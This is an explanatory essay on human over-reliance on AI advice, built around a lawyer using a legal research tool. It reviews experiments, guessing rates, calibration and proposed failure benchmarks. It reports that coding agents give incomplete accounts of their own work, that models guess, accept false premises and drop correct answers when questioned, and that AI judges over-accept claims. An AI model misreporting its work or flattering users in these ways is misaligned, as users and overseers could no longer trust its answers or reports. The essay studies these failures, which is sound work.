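Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to make people more careful. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again.

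One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves.

On the LSAT questions, when people's first answers differed from the advice, they switched to it at these rates:

| Advice | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
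|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer removed | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and removing the answer both clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People also accepted less of the right advice, but those decreases could have been due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely statistically significant and the researchers made many comparisons.

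None of the changes significantly improved that ratio in the bean-counting task. Removing the answer made people less likely to move towards the advice at all. The share who did so fell from 85 to 57 per cent when the advice was unhelpful, and from 91 to 67 per cent when it would have helped.

A reminder that appears with every answer can only make people think harder, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial with the words "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail" in its title.

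Highlighting varies with the answer, but it is easy to misread. The researchers marked a word in red if the model had given it a probability below about 37 per cent, which is not the probability that the statement is true. A model might split the probability between "held" and "ruled", which mean the same thing in a case summary, yet give a false case name a high probability. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw the advice without highlighting.

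Across all the LSAT groups, participants' confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. A lawyer who feels more confident after consulting her tool should therefore be careful about treating that confidence as evidence that she decided correctly.

Later work suggests what careful users do differently. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible false information in a model's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who adopted little of the false information tended to read the task carefully first, while those who adopted more of it often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. The experiment did not test a remedy, and careful readers may have other good habits that explain the difference.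 Still, a trainer could reasonably advise the lawyer to read the contract and sketch her own argument before opening the draft.

Prompts that ask people to think have had less success. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts with people reviewing an AI's work on writing tasks. People who saw "Assumptions" prompts missed fewer errors than those who saw "WhatIf" prompts, but neither group clearly differed from people who saw no prompt. The prompts also had no clear effect on how often people doubted correct work.

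Together, these experiments suggest that people need information about which answers are wrong. Sources can provide it if they are good and people read them. Warnings and extra effort mostly affect how willing people are to accept any answer.

### What the model's own behaviour adds

A model can also inform users by declining to answer when it can't answer reliably. This would especially help the lawyer catch omissions. If the tool reported that it could not identify the other state's leading case, she would know what to look for.

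Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. It takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate was 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor.

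Suppose two models can each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. One guesses on 51 per cent of the rest and gives about 15 wrong answers, so more than one in six of its answers is wrong. The other guesses on 10 per cent and gives three wrong answers, or about one in 24. Both give the same number of correct answers, but a user should trust an answer from the second model much more.

The guessing rate alone isn't enough to choose a tool, because a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, zero. The test also covers general facts, and a legal tool that searches a database may behave differently.

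A model's output can also express confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues found that this helped people when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the lawyer which statements to check first. She would learn more from a model that reported 95 per cent for some statements and 40 per cent for others, if those figures were accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

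A user's question can introduce an error. Williams describes research on "contra-factual bias", a model's tendency to accept a false premise. If the lawyer asks why the other state's courts require written notice when they don't, the tool may explain the imaginary rule instead of correcting her. She could first ask whether the rule exists.

A tool that carries out a long task should also report what went wrong, such as a database that failed to load. Otherwise the lawyer could mistake a failed search for one that found nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions that identified seven recurring kinds of mismatch between developers and AI agents, including one in how the agents reported their progress. Most of the episodes created extra work for developers and reduced their trust rather than causing damage.

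### Checking an agent's account of its work

The lawyer has to judge a model's account of its work as another piece of output, because the model writes both the account and the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted how many actions coding agents mention in their reports. They also measured how much of the work a reader could infer from the report alone, and found that an AI model could reconstruct only about a fifth of the logged actions.

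Using a second model to check the account creates the same problem, because that model may also be unreliable. The researchers had a model judge whether the log supported claims that simpler matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person who read the same material accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A newer model might do better, but someone would first have to test it against human judgements.

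The log itself is better evidence because ordinary software records each action as it happens. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three earlier user studies in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

A vendor of legal software could produce a short list of the tool's searches, including any that failed, directly from the log rather than asking the model to write it. The lawyer could then see whether the tool had searched the right state's appellate decisions, though she would still have to judge whether it had searched for the right thing.

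### Trusting as a continuing process

John Lee later came to think that calibration was too narrow a goal. In 2021, he and Erin Chiou argued from a review of recent research that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the people who work with it.

Researchers who study calibration mostly ask how automation affects people's trust. Chiou and Lee want them to also study how people can influence the automation, how each side's actions affect what the other does next, and whether the two cooperate well and recover from surprises. Chiou and Lee think that as automation becomes more capable, its responsiveness and its ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

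Suppose a navigation system sends a driver towards a flooded road. A driver with calibrated trust knows that the system is right 95 per cent of the time, but this doesn't help her much when she can see the water. With a responsive system, she can report the flood and get another route. She can also tell it that she would rather arrive late than drive on a mountain road at night. She learns from each exchange whether the system takes account of what she knows and wants.

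Questioning automation, correcting it and seeing how it adjusts are most useful in situations that nobody foresaw, where there is no record to calibrate trust against. For example, when a county judge insists on an unusual form of motion, a local lawyer can describe the requirement to her research tool and check whether the next draft follows it, without needing an error rate for motions of that kind.

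The lawyer from out of state benefits less from responsiveness, because she doesn't know what to correct. She could tell the tool that her client wants to avoid a long trial, but not that it has left out the leading case. Responsiveness helps when the user has information that the tool lacks, but she still needs evidence of the tool's reliability when its information may be better than hers.

Language models also tend to be too agreeable, so a tool may abandon a correct answer when the lawyer questions it. A useful tool would change its answer when she supplied a new fact and keep it when she only expressed doubt. Designers could test this by challenging right and wrong answers equally often and counting how many of each the tool changes.

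### Shared evidence about legal tools

Williams wants computer scientists and lawyers to build a shared system for measuring how legal AI tools fail. It would report error rates separately for each task and type of error. Each result would be listed with the conditions under which it holds, including the tool's version, the jurisdiction and the kind of document.

Suppose the system published results for 500 contract motions under the other state's law, and the current version of the lawyer's tool had left a controlling case out of 14 per cent of them. In the earlier example, fresh research was worth doing if the chance of a missing case was above 10.7 per cent, so she should do the research. If the figure were 3 per cent, she could reasonably spend the time on something else, unless a rule required the research.

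Such figures would come partly from benchmarks, which are shared tests with reference answers. LegalBench has 162 tasks that test legal reasoning, such as spotting an issue or interpreting a clause. Williams points out that it measures what a model can do, while the lawyer needs to know how often the model fails on the briefs and motions she writes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a test of legal work by AI agents that is closer to what she needs. The name of its score, "Hallucination-Gated All-Pass Rate", suggests that work with invented content gets no credit. But she couldn't learn from one overall score for legal work how a tool handles a particular state's law.

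Benchmarks also need maintenance. A vendor may update its tool every few months, and a new decision or statute can make a reference answer wrong. Williams reports that most machine-learning benchmarks get no maintenance after release, and cites a proposal for a legal benchmark that would be rerun every quarter.

Public tests can't cover every kind of work, so Williams also proposes software that lets organisations test tools on their own documents without exposing client secrets. It would have to be simple enough for a legal aid office with no technical staff to use. The lawyer's firm might take 50 old motions from the other state, ask a lawyer there to list the cases each should cite, and check which of those cases the tool leaves out.

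If the tool missed nothing in those 50 motions, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent. It might also do better on old motions than on new ones, because the model's training data may have included the courts' decisions.

Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Two good lawyers may disagree about which cases a motion must cite, and the choice can depend on strategy. Williams would allow several sets of reference answers, but leaves open who should maintain them and settle conflicts between them. Scoring is also difficult because people do it reliably but slowly, and a second AI model would itself need testing, as the coding-agent study shows.

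An organisation can easily count how often reviewers accept a tool's first draft unchanged, but Williams notes that a high rate could mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. To tell these apart, the organisation could plant a few known errors and see how many the reviewers catch. This would also help fill a gap he finds in studies of legal AI, which measure how often tools fail but not how likely people are to notice.

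Outside testers can usually see what a commercial tool produces but not how it works. Williams therefore thinks that the failure rates they find should be treated as minimums. More testing would reduce the uncertainty about familiar kinds of legal motion, but it could not provide a failure rate for a new statute, a replacement model that the vendor has just installed, or a local requirement that the testers did not know about.
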